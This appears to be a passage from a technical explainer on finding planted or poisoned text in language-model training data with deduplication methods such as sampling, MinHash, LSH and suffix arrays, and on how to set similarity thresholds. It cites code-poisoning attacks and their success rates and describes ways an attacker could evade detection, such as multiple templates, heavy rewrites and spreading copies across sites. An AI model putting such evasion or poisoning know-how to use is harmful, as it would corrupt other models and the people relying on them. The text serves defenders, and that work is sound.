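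Adding clean data makes an injection harder to find without necessarily weakening it. Tripling the data multiplies the comparisons needed to find the poison by nine. In one trial, Aghakhani and colleagues enlarged the training set from 80,000 files to 240,000 and kept the same 160 poison files. The best success rate of TrojanPuzzle, their attack that conceals part of the unsafe code, stayed at 55%. Of the other two attacks, Covert stayed at 80% and Simple fell from 80% to 77.5%.

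*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in studying the effects of deduplication on web text. It simulates a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document would appear only once. But because every document has copies, the sample would still contain about 2,500 matching pairs among its million documents, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document. If only one document in the collection had 100 copies, the chance that the sample would include two of them would be about 1 in 80,000.

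Small samples work much better for estimating what a collection contains overall than for finding matching pairs. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that a 0.25% sample recovered 76.83% of the tokens extracted from the full collection, and that the estimated shares of different content categories had a weighted relative error of around 5% at the lowest sampling rate. Every sampled text contributes to such an estimate, but a match can be found only if both members of the pair are sampled, which has a 1 in 160,000 chance of happening for any given pair in a 0.25% sample.

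### Several groups and missed copies

An attacker can make sampling harder by using several templates. Aghakhani and colleagues' 160 poison files came from ten originals, with 16 copies of each. Each group of 16 contains 120 matching pairs, so the ten groups contain 1,200, whereas 160 copies of a single original would contain 12,720. A random pair is therefore about ten times less likely to match, and a defender would need to sample about 8 million pairs, instead of 750,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one match.

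Splitting the planted files into smaller groups does less to hide them when every pair within a sample is compared. A sample of 2,400 of the 80,000 files would have a 95% chance of catching a pair from a single group of 160, but only a 57% chance of catching a pair from at least one of the ten smaller groups. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 5,000 files and 12.5 million comparisons, between four and five times as many as for the single group. The comparisons would still take only a few hours. The attacker would gain more by making each of the 160 files from a different original, since no two planted files would then be copies of each other.

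The measure will also miss some copies. How much this matters depends on whether it misses whole texts or individual pairs. Suppose the attacker has rewritten half of the 100 copies so heavily that they match nothing. Only 50 useful copies remain, and a sample of 5,000 out of 100,000 detects the injection 71% of the time instead of 96%. To make up for this, the defender has to double the sample and quadruple the comparisons. If instead every copy can match, but the measure misses each pair with a probability of one half, detection falls only to about 90%. A sample that contains five copies has ten pairs, and the measure is unlikely to miss all ten. (This assumes independent misses, which is generous, since one unusual edit can spoil every pair that contains the edited text.)

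To estimate how much a measure misses, a defender needs pairs chosen some other way. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, used one neural network to propose near-duplicates and people to confirm them. Three experts later judged 450 further pairs. They found no near-duplicates among 300 pairs sampled with two other image-similarity measures, but they found 26 among 150 pairs that a different neural network had picked, and 17 of those were new to the benchmark. The 300 pairs alone would have suggested that the original search had missed almost nothing.

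### From one pair to the whole group

Once a sample has produced a suspicious pair, the defender can compare either text with the other N − 1 texts in the collection. At a millisecond per comparison, this takes 100 seconds for 100,000 texts. For a billion texts, it takes about 12 days on one core, or about 17 minutes on 1,000 cores.

Someone should read a matching pair before starting a search, because most matches may be innocent. Lee, Ng and Shim took about 800,000 records from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. A random pair of these records had a 1 in 11 million chance of a cosine similarity above 0.9, which amounts to about 29,000 pairs. Planting 100 near-copies in such a collection would add 4,950 pairs, and about six out of seven matches in a random sample would still be ordinary. Arora and Zhang had a comparable problem with generated pictures of bedrooms, where the five closest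 pairs all contained the same corrupted noise pattern.

If the planted text sits inside longer pages, the defender will do better to search for the passage that the two texts share. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), which presents a set of mathematical problems about wireless communication, used such a search to check whether its problems already occurred in a large collection of scientific papers. It indexed the 13-grams in the problems, then looked up each 13-gram from the papers in that index. Sixteen parallel processes on one workstation checked 12.9 billion 13-grams, using about 6 GB of memory. The index covers only the problems, so its size doesn't grow with the collection. The same design would suit a defender with a handful of suspicious passages, although the paper acknowledges that it does not rule out paraphrases.

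A query finds only texts that resemble it. For the 160 poison files, a sample of 5,000 would on average contain a matching pair from two or three of the ten groups. Searching with those pairs would recover about 42 files and leave the other 118 in place. To find the rest, the defender could look up who published the 42 files and examine what else those accounts have posted. Repeating the search with each newly found copy also makes sense, because an attacker may have edited some copies so much that they are closer to other copies than to the first query.

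### Sampling within a source, an account or a period

The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of N/k, so it drops sharply where the planted texts are concentrated. Suppose 100,000 texts come from 50 websites, 2,000 from each, and the attacker has put all 100 copies on one site. The copies make up 5% of that site's texts, so a sample of 95 texts, which takes about 4,500 comparisons, gives a 95% chance of finding a pair of them. The defender doesn't know which site to check, but can sample 95 texts from every site and compare them within each site. This takes roughly 220,000 comparisons, against 11 million for a sample from the whole collection, and the number of texts to read is about the same.

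Dividing by time works the same way. Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb dataset from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed near-copies within each snapshot separately. Suppose a billion texts were spread evenly over 96 snapshots and an attacker's 250 copies all arrived in one of them. Sampling every snapshot separately would take about 1.9 trillion comparisons instead of 180 trillion. At difflib-fast's speeds, a single 12-core computer would need between 23 and 80 days to make them. A developer with many computers could reduce that to hours.

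For data that users submit, the defender can often compare every pair of texts from one account. An account with 200 submissions has only 19,900 pairs, which take about 20 seconds to compare at a millisecond each. This will flag many honest people who repeat themselves, and it will miss an attacker who posts once from each of 100 accounts. To catch that attacker, the defender could take one text from every account opened in the same week and compare them.

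Sampling each site separately no longer saves work if the attacker spreads the copies evenly. With two copies on each of the 50 websites, sampling 95 texts per site would find a matching pair only about 11% of the time. A single sample of the same total size, compared across all the sites, would still find one 95% of the time. To guard against both kinds of attack, a defender should compare texts across sources as well as within them.

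Grouping texts by content avoids the need to guess where the attacker posted. Lee, Ng and Shim did this with locality-sensitive hashing, an index that tends to put similar texts in the same bucket. In the DBLP data, 4% of the pairs within a bucket had a similarity above 0.9, more than 400,000 times the rate among random pairs. The buckets contained 86% of all pairs above that threshold.

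## How are near-copies found without comparing every pair?

A program can avoid comparing every pair by computing a short value from each text and then comparing only texts whose values match. Hashing whole texts works this way but finds only exact copies. *CMASS* (2026), which builds tests for search systems on a web collection called ClimbMix, lists the collection's 20 largest groups of identical documents. Two of these groups contain the same visible text and differ by one byte of white space. Finding near-copies requires an index that still matches texts after small edits.

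### MinHash

MinHash reduces each text to a short list of numbers, called its signature. A program can estimate the Jaccard similarity of any two texts by comparing their signatures. The program first breaks a text into shingles. A hash function gives each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest.

This works because, when the distinct shingles of two texts are pooled, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both texts, they have the same minimum. If it occurs in only one, the other text has a larger minimum. The chance of equal minimums is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity. For the two Acme sentences, with three-word shingles, it is one third.

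A single hash function shows only whether two texts' minimums agree, so the program uses k different functions and estimates similarity from the share that agree. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the true similarity. With 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.5, the error is about 0.06, so estimates between 0.38 and 0.62 are common. With 112 functions and a similarity of 0.8, it is about 0.04. About a hundred functions are enough to tell a near-copy from an unrelated text, but not to tell a similarity of 0.79 from 0.81. Halving the error takes four times as many functions.

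### Locality-sensitive hashing

Signatures make each comparison cheap but don't reduce the number of pairs. For that, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, usually called rows. Two texts become candidates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s:

1. The chance that all r numbers in a given band agree is s^r.
2. The chance that they don't is 1 − s^r.
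3. The chance that all b bands fail to agree is (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The chance that at least one band agrees is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

To find candidates, the program sorts the texts by the contents of their first band, which places texts with matching first bands next to each other. It then does the same for each of the other bands. As long as the buckets stay small, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of texts.

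Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 rows for FineWeb. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, each band has a 10% chance (0.75^8) of matching, and the chance that at least one of the 14 matches is 77%. That chance drops to 5% at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.2% at 0.33, the Acme pair's similarity on three-word shingles. FineWeb's index would always miss the Acme pair, because it uses five-word shingles and the pair has none in common. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several multilingual web collections, also uses 14 bands of 8 rows, but with five-character shingles. The Acme pair's similarity on those is 0.58, which gives it a 16% chance of becoming a candidate, but it would almost certainly fail that pipeline's next step, which requires an estimated similarity above 0.8.

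In 2021, Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 rows, or 9,000 hashes per text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of preparing training data, found that this took too much computation and used 93 bands of 15 to get a similar result. Settings still vary widely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open language models trained on Dolma 3, gives 26 bands of 11. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes a collection of several billion program files, gives 17 bands of 15, and CMASS gives 73 bands of 7. The table shows the chance, calculated from the formula, that a pair becomes a candidate under each setting.

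| Setting | Bands × rows | s = 0.33 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CMASS* | 73 × 7 | 3.3% | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Penedo and colleagues | 14 × 8 | 0.2% | 5% | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 67% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| *UltraData-Code* | 17 × 15 | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 20% | 46% | 98% |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 76% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

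More rows per band make an index stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. Using many of both makes the cut-off sharper, so Lee and colleagues, who used 80 times as many hashes as Penedo and colleagues, got a sharper cut-off. The chances in the UltraData-Code row assume that one shared band is enough, but the pipeline requires two or three for some file types, so the real chances for those files are lower.

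These percentages are for a single pair, but an injection contains many. A hundred sentences as similar as the Acme pair form 4,950 pairs. With three-word shingles, 14 bands of 8 would flag about ten of these as candidates on average. Ten pairs would be plenty to raise an alarm, but too few to filter out the injection. In practice nobody would see them, because pipelines that check candidates discard pairs with a similarity of 0.33.

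### Checking the candidates

The slower pairwise scores are still useful for checking candidate pairs. Lee and colleagues computed the actual Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. If it was above 0.8, they also computed the edit similarity and required that to be above 0.8. The whole procedure used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours on C4, less than 1% of their estimate for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same dataset.

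The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes much the same design for a training set of 23.8 trillion tokens, with exact hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance. To save time, the pipeline removes some texts in very repetitive clusters without completing the edit-distance check. A large injection could well form such a cluster. Penedo and colleagues did no second check and counted any two documents with a matching band as duplicates.

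### Linking pairs into clusters

Pipelines usually link the matching pairs into clusters before deciding what to delete. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other. This helps when the index has missed some pairs, because a copy needs only one detected match to join the rest.

It can also join texts that have nothing in common. For example, if each new version of a 100-word text replaces another 15 of the original words, it has an edit similarity of 0.85 to the version before it. The eighth text in this chain has none of the original words left, yet a threshold of 0.8 puts it in the same cluster as the first. An investigator might want that result if an attacker had edited copies of copies, but ordinary web templates form chains too.

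Most clusters are small. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters of just two pages, but also 280 with more than 5,000 pages each, the largest with 250,933. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open language model, describes its large clusters as mostly disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar templates, so a defender can't treat size alone as a sign of an attack.

Some developers limit the chains. The Olmo 3 pipeline links candidates into clusters and then rechecks each cluster. It computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and runs a second, stricter index on larger ones. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes an index for collections that keep growing. It avoids chains by handling each band separately and keeping one document per bucket, partly because common boilerplate would otherwise produce enormous clusters.

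### Repeated passages and other indexes

MinHash compares whole documents, whereas a suffix array can find a short comment repeated under many different articles. To build one, a program joins all the texts into one long string and sorts every position in it by the text that starts there. Lee and colleagues use the example of "banana", whose six endings in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two endings that begin with the repeated "ana" are next to each other. In a training set, two copies of a passage also end up next to each other, however far apart they were, and one pass through the sorted list finds them.

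The method needs a lot of memory. The suffix array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 took 1.5 terabytes, and building it took just under 12 hours on a 96-core machine. The method marked 7.18% of C4's tokens as part of a repeated passage. The Olmo 3 pipeline splits its documents into 56 parts, builds an array for each, and looks only for repeated runs of at least 500 bytes. The comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment averaged a little over 200 bytes, so this step would leave them in place unless they were part of a repeated passage that long.

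If the defender already knows the passage, it is simpler to search for its 13-grams, or runs of 13 tokens. To decide what counts as a match, the defender can use the rule from the Beam pipeline's check for test questions, which removes any document that contains at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-grams. The percentage is based on the question's 13-grams, so a document's length doesn't lower it.

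SimHash, an alternative to MinHash, turns a text into a single row of bits. The program hashes each word to a row of ones and zeros and keeps a total for each position, adding the word's weight for a one and subtracting it for a zero. Positions with a positive total become ones and the others become zeros. Texts with mostly the same words get rows that differ in few places. *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans up text scanned from books, uses rows of 128 bits and counts two paragraphs as duplicates if at most five bits differ. It cuts each row into six bands. Five differences can affect at most five bands, so duplicates always match in at least one band, and the index finds every such pair. The search through 1.4 billion paragraphs fits in 48 gigabytes of memory.

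That definition is very strict, however. A difference of five bits out of 128 corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.99. The Acme pair, whose cosine similarity is 0.80 on word counts, should differ in about 26 bits. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) notes that SimHash needs much less storage and computation than MinHash, but cites work in which MinHash generally gave better results.

A Bloom filter can only show whether an item has come up before. It is a long row of bits, all initially zero. For each item, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to one. If those bits are all one already, the program treats the item as a repeat. It sometimes wrongly flags a new item as a repeat, because other items have set the same bits, but it never misses a true repeat. K2-V2's developers ran a Bloom filter before MinHash to reduce the work, since the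 filter's memory use stays constant. But a filter has to be big enough from the start. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a MinHash index built on Bloom filters wrongly rejected more and more new documents once the collection had outgrown its planned size.

### What large pipelines remove

Pipelines remove between a few percent and almost 90% of the data, depending on the collection and on which texts they compare with each other.

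| Source | Method | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | exact hashing | 38.7 billion documents | 12.7 billion | about two thirds |
| *Olmo 3* | MinHash, in 32 parts | 12.7 billion documents | 9.8 billion | about a quarter |
| Penedo and colleagues | MinHash within each snapshot | 36 trillion tokens | 20 trillion | 44% |
| Penedo and colleagues | MinHash across all snapshots | 36 trillion tokens | 4 trillion | 89% |
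| *UltraData-Code* | MinHash within each file type | about 7.1 billion files | 3.98 billion | 44% |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | MinHash | 1.08 million documents | 0.96 million | 11% |
| Lee and colleagues, C4 | MinHash and edit similarity | 360 million pages | about 350 million | 3% |

C4's share is low partly because its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. The UltraData-Code figure includes about 472 million data files that the pipeline dropped for other reasons. That pipeline also keeps half of each cluster, so it would keep eight files from a cluster of 16 poison files.

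Splitting a collection into parts saves memory but lets near-copies through. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes exact copies across the whole collection but runs MinHash separately in 32 parts. If documents go to the parts at random, two near-copies have a 1 in 32 chance of ending up in the same part. Out of 16 near-copies, about 13 would survive this step on average. Out of 250, about 32 would survive, one in each part. The later suffix-array step could still cut long passages that the survivors share. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same weakness in suffix arrays, where the number of parts and their contents determine which copies the program can detect.

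Developers may also have good reasons not to compare documents across the whole dataset. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots, their model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the data that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore compared documents only within each snapshot, which gave better models. However, this method would leave all 96 copies of an attacker's page that appeared once in every snapshot.

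Time and storage are less of an obstacle than they used to be. Yang and colleagues built an index of a billion documents in about 1.75 hours with a single process, not counting the time to compute the signatures. The index takes 128 bytes per document on disk, whereas a conventional in-memory index needed about 6.5 kilobytes per document and exceeded a 900-gigabyte limit after 174 million documents. They added the documents in 40 batches and compared each batch with everything before it, so an index of this kind can match copies that an attacker planted months apart. They report having used the system on more than 30 billion documents.

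### What an investigator gains and loses

An index includes every text, whereas a sample contains two planted copies only by luck. With 14 bands of 8, the formula gives two copies with a similarity of 0.85 a 98.8% chance of sharing a bucket, regardless of the collection's size, provided both are in the same index.

The pipelines use these matches to delete text, but an investigator would want to know who posted each copy, where and when. A cluster of 250 pages that appeared on 250 unrelated sites in one week looks different from a licence notice that has been spreading for ten years. Deduplication then leaves one page and no record of the other 249. Penedo and colleagues kept a random member of each cluster. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recently crawled version, which is the wrong one for finding out where a text first appeared.

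Many pipelines start with exact hashing, which can hide the simplest injections. If an attacker posts 250 identical pages, the Olmo 3 pipeline reduces them to one before MinHash starts. Someone who later searched the MinHash clusters for suspicious groups would see only a single page with no cluster.

Yang and colleagues' index records which batch each entry came from, so an operator can withdraw a whole dataset. An investigator could use a match to find which batch contained a similar text, but not which text it was, because the index stores only the hashed bands. The Beam pipeline records the source document of every stretch of text in the final training set. That would help trace a poisoned passage that got through, but the record doesn't cover the copies the pipeline removed.

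Keeping this evidence would take little extra work or storage. The Olmo 3 pipeline already gives each document in a cluster an identifier for that cluster before it deletes anything. Saving an eight-byte cluster number for all 12.7 billion documents would take about 100 gigabytes. The addresses and crawl dates would take more, but still far less than the text itself. RedPajama v2, an open collection of 84 Common Crawl snapshots that Penedo and colleagues describe, keeps the duplicates and labels them, so anyone can examine the groups before deciding what to remove.

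## Where should the similarity threshold be set?

A sample or an index gives the defender pairs of texts with similarity scores, and the defender must then decide how high a score counts as a match. A high threshold misses copies that the attacker has edited, while a low one flags unrelated texts. False alarms are a bigger problem here than in most kinds of screening because there are far more pairs than texts.

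### False alarms among pairs

In the earlier example, there are 100 planted copies among 100,000 texts. A sample of 5,000 texts forms about 12.5 million pairs, and on average about 12 of them consist of two planted copies. If one unrelated pair in a million scores above the threshold, the sample also contains about 12 false matches, so about half of the flagged pairs are wrong.

A larger sample doesn't raise the proportion of matches that are true, because true and false matches both grow with the square of the sample size. Comparing all 100,000 texts would produce 4,950 planted pairs and about 5,000 false ones. The proportion depends on the share of texts that are planted. If that share is 0.1%, one pair in a million is planted. If it is 0.01%, one pair in 100 million is planted, and the same threshold would give about 100 false matches for every true one.

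A test that examined each text separately could tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate than a pairwise comparison. At a rate of one in a million, it would probably flag none of 100,000 honest texts. A pairwise comparison with the same rate per pair gives each text 99,999 chances to match another. If the false matches are scattered at random, nearly 10% of the honest texts will match at least one other, and in a set of a million texts, 63% will. False matches are tolerable in an alarm based on a sample, since a person can read 25 flagged pairs in about an hour, but an automatic filter with the same threshold could delete thousands of honest texts.

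Measured rates of near-duplicate pairs vary enormously between collections. The pipeline in *SomaliWeb v1*, which required a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 on three-word shingles, found 82,679 clusters containing 196,575 web pages. Linking that many pages into clusters takes at least 113,896 matching pairs, or about one in 5 million pairs in the collection. In the bibliography records from the sampling example, the rate was one in 11 million. But in the newspapers that Silcock and colleagues used to test their methods, about one pair in 1,800 came from the same original article. At that rate, a measure that detected every reprint would flag about 6,800 honest pairs in the 5,000-text sample, along with the 12 planted ones.

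### Missed copies

Raising the threshold soon excludes many edited copies, because the defender never sees the template and must compare copies with each other, and two copies differ more from each other than either does from the template. Suppose the attacker replaces one word in ten at random places in each copy, so that each has a sequence-matching ratio of 0.90 with the template. Two copies agree only where neither has changed, which is 81% of the words, so their ratio is about 0.81. Their Jaccard similarity on five-word shingles is only about 0.21. For two copies to reach 0.8 on that measure, the attacker could replace only about one word in 85 in each.

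A similarity threshold can also miss partial copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses a threshold of 0.8 on five-word shingles. This removed 418 of 298,102 documents, mainly repeat uploads of the same scan and newspaper issues catalogued under several identifiers. A later check measured what share of a document's text also occurred in the training set. For 180 of the 2,944 documents sampled for testing (about 6%), the share was at least half, even though the earlier search had not removed them. According to the paper, its index also proposes a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.8 only 77% of the time, so the threshold is not a sharp cutoff in practice.

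### Thresholds in use

Most published pipelines set a Jaccard threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, but the choice often varies even for similar data. For source code, *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.85, whereas *Granite Code Models* (2024) uses 0.7 and calls the approach aggressive. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) uses 0.85 to find repeats in a medical collection where one paper can have several DOIs (publication identifiers). *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) uses 0.8 for an energy-sector model and, to reduce computation, compares only a random tenth of the documents in each bucket with the rest.

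*TuneAhead* (2026) uses a similarity threshold for a different purpose, to help predict how well fine-tuning will go. It measures the share of pairs in the fine-tuning set that match, with 0.9 as an example threshold. An injection would hardly change this share, since 100 planted copies among 100,000 records would raise it by only one in a million.

| Source | Texts | Measure and unit | Threshold | Purpose |
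|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | web pages, news, Wikipedia | Jaccard on five-word shingles, then edit similarity on tokens | 0.8 for both | less repetition and memorisation |
| Lee and colleagues | the same | unbroken run of tokens | 50 tokens | the same |
| Kocetkov and colleagues | program files | Jaccard on words | 0.85 | better code models |
| *Granite Code Models* | program files, GitHub issues | Jaccard on whole files | 0.7 | more varied training data |
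| Penedo and colleagues | web pages | matching MinHash band, five-word shingles | about 0.75 | better benchmark scores |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | multilingual web pages | estimated Jaccard, five-character shingles | 0.8 | one copy across several collections |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | Somali web pages | Jaccard, three-word shingles | 0.80 | a cleaner collection |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | old Polish texts | Jaccard, five-word shingles | 0.8 | keeping test documents out of training |
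| *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* | medical documents | Jaccard, 5-grams | 0.85 | removing papers with several DOIs |
| *Towards EnergyGPT* | energy documents | Jaccard on whole documents | 0.8 | removing repeated documents |
| *TuneAhead* | fine-tuning examples | Jaccard on sets of tokens | 0.9 (example) | predicting fine-tuning results |

These pipelines all set their thresholds to improve data quality or make testing fair, not to expose planted text. The thresholds also can't be compared directly because the pipelines use shingles of different lengths.

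Lee and colleagues explain their choices in more detail than most. They tried similarity thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, each with its own index settings, and plotted the scores of all the pairs that each index proposed. Both distributions thinned out at about the same point, which they took as a sign that the index was catching most of the real near-duplicates. To choose a minimum length for repeated passages, they looked at how often runs of each length recur and found that matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary text. They then read matches of 25 tokens, found no false ones, and doubled the minimum to 50 to be safe. The longer minimum makes it less likely that legitimate text is removed by mistake, but a defender looking for short planted comments might prefer 25.

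The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the model's developers accept some false matches to gain speed and catch more duplicates. This makes sense for a company with more text than it needs, because wrongly deleting a page does almost no harm and nobody has to read the matches. False matches are a bigger problem in a search for an injection, where someone does have to read them.

### The newspaper test

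Silcock and colleagues tested thresholds on NEWS-COPY, a dataset of newspaper articles with 122,876 pairs known to come from the same original. Newspapers suit this test because local papers reprint an agency story within a short time, so annotators can find nearly all its copies by reading one day's front pages.

The labelled articles came from two consecutive days in 1930, one day in 1955 and one in 1974. A program first linked any articles whose overlap in five-word shingles exceeded 1%, which produced large, loose groups. Trained student assistants then removed false links, merged groups that belonged together, and checked every article still without a group. Two people independently labelled 8,512 pairs and agreed on 98.1% of them. Two articles counted as copies if they came from one original, however much an editor had cut. Separate reports of the same event did not count, even when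 they contained the same quotation.

The researchers chose the settings using the 1955 day, then applied them to the other days. For the shingle methods, they tried runs of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 15 words with various thresholds, and three-word shingles agreed best with the human grouping. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with that grouping.

| Method | 1930 and 1974 together | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
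| MinHash | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Jaccard similarity of every pair | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Embedding model trained on reprints | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| The same, plus a second model that reads both articles together | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The threshold from 1955 worked reasonably well for 1974 but badly for 1930, when the scanned text was worse. It did not transfer to the modern web. On two parts of C4, news articles and patents, the MinHash settings from the newspaper test flagged 40 times as many pairs as the embedding model, many of them false. The researchers switched to ten-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, after which MinHash found about a tenth as many groups of news articles as the embedding model. When they checked samples of the news groups that only one method found, 44% of the MinHash groups were false, against 20% for the embedding model.

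The embedding model made a different kind of mistake. In the newspaper test, 48 of 50 false matches were separate reports of the same story, and 24 of 50 missed copies had lost their opening, their middle or most of their length. Nobody in the test was trying to avoid detection, so a defender should expect lower scores against someone who is.

### Honest near-copies

Most near-copies have ordinary causes. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and differed only in names, places, products and dates. In one pair, the pages offer parking near different restaurants, Pop Tacos and Il Sole, in almost identical words, and both recommend booking with the same company. This is the structure one would expect from planted advertising. In another pair, one page praises a website's "unwavering" staff and the other its "unshakable" staff, as if someone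 had swapped in synonyms to get past a filter.

Many copies of news articles come from news agencies. Lee and colleagues classed 13.6% of a collection of 31 million news articles as near-duplicates, compared with 0.4% of English Wikipedia pages. Most of the Wikipedia duplicates they saw were automatically generated pages, such as sports results. Smaller Wikipedias can have more of these pages, and *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes a step that compares articles within clusters to look for templated or low-effort articles in the South Slavic editions.

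Copying is even more common in code, because programmers reuse each other's work and "fork" projects, copying whole repositories to develop them separately. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. Of the distinct files with permissive licences, 38.6% were near-duplicates of others. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) compared blocks of code after excluding those with identical tokens. About 37% of the remaining GitHub blocks had a near-copy on the same site, as did about 16% of those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

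Shared text can make unrelated items match, whether it is a licence in code files or a long instruction in fine-tuning records. The full MIT licence, which is popular for open software, is roughly 170 words long, so it can easily be longer than the code in a short file. Fine-tuning data also contains many templated records, since its makers often generate thousands from one sentence such as "Classify the sentiment of this review".

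### The cost of removing too much

Removing more near-copies doesn't always produce better data. When Penedo and colleagues removed repeats across all their web snapshots, the 2013 pages they discarded were better training data than the ones they kept.

They attribute most of the benefit to breaking up enormous clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages. Removing clusters with fewer than about 100 members can do harm, perhaps because a page that crawlers find year after year is more likely to be worth reading than one that appears once. They also tried milder ways of removing repeats across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. These removed 72% to 85% of the remaining tokens, and every resulting model was worse.

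Many injections would form clusters similar in size to small groups of good pages. The 160 poison files in the code experiment, for example, formed ten groups of 16. A filter strict enough to remove every group of 16 near-copies would also remove many small groups of good pages.

But the effect depends on the data. In Kocetkov and colleagues' experiments with Python code, removing near-duplicates improved the models every time, and Lee and colleagues found that it left model quality unchanged or slightly better. Penedo and colleagues changed which pages they compared rather than the threshold, so their result doesn't show how much a lower threshold would reduce quality. It does suggest using two thresholds, a low one to decide which pairs to examine and a higher one to delete text automatically.

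### Setting a threshold for one source

Because the right threshold depends on the source, a defender should set it with data from that source. One way to do this is:

1. Take a trusted part of the source, such as posts from before the period under suspicion, and clean it in the same way as the new data.
2. Draw a few million random pairs from it and score them.
3. Decide how many false matches people have time to read, and find the score that would produce about that many.
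4. Plant test copies with known edits in a separate copy of the new data, run the whole search, and count how many it finds.
5. Have people read the flagged pairs, and adjust the threshold if most are false or if too many test copies have slipped through.

If reviewers can read 50 false matches from the 12.5 million pairs in the 5,000-text sample, the threshold should be a score that only one trusted pair in 250,000 exceeds. Among 3 million trusted pairs, this is roughly the twelfth-highest score, and scoring them all takes about 50 minutes at a millisecond per pair. If none of the 3 million pairs exceeds a given score, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than one trusted pair in a million does.

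Someone should read the top-scoring trusted pairs. If they all contain the same licence, stripping the licence before comparing documents is better than raising the threshold for everything. If they turn out to be an older injection, a threshold based on the trusted data would miss similar injections.

Twelve pairs are a small sample for setting a threshold. The Beam developers faced a similar problem when testing a program that finds pages with runaway repetition, because such pages are rare and a random sample would have contained too few. They oversampled the risky kinds of page, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the overall error rates right. A defender could do the same by drawing extra pairs from shared buckets in an index.

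The test copies should include each kind of edit the defender worries about, such as replaced words, reordered sentences, cuts, and a short passage pasted into a long page. Detections should be counted separately for each kind, because an average would hide a kind that the search always misses. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the search finds 90 of 100 independent test pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The test copies must also stay out of the developer's final training data.

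A source with several kinds of text may need several thresholds. *UltraData-Code* sets a separate matching rule for each file extension, which makes sense when configuration files resemble each other far more than programs do. The newspaper results suggest repeating the whole procedure whenever the source or the text extraction changes.

### Signs of coordination

Raising the threshold is a poor way to separate injected texts from ordinary copies, because ordinary copies are often exact. At a threshold of 0.95, the search still flags every copied licence and reprinted news story, but it misses the planted texts that the attacker edited. Keeping the threshold fairly low and checking what the matching texts have in common besides their wording usually works better.

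A defender can rule out most chance matches by ignoring pairs and looking only for groups of three or more. In the 5,000-text sample, 12 random false matches would nearly always be isolated pairs, whereas the planted copies match each other. The sample contains at least three planted copies 88% of the time, down from 96% for at least two, but a false group of three or more appears in only about 6% of samples. Raising the similarity threshold would rarely cut false alarms this much with so small a loss in detection.

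Ordinary copies form large groups as well. In their web test, Silcock and colleagues skipped any group of more than 1,000 news articles. The embedding model found 27 of these, mostly templates for things like crime reports and obituaries. Skipping them was reasonable for a study of reprints, but a defender who did the same might miss the largest injections.

Counting the accounts or sites behind a set of near-duplicates helps distinguish templates from coordinated injection. Lee and colleagues found that the web addresses with the highest proportion of near-duplicates in C4 tended to belong to sites selling many similar products. Near-identical pages on one shop's website are therefore unremarkable, but near-identical comments from a hundred accounts with no visible connection need an explanation.

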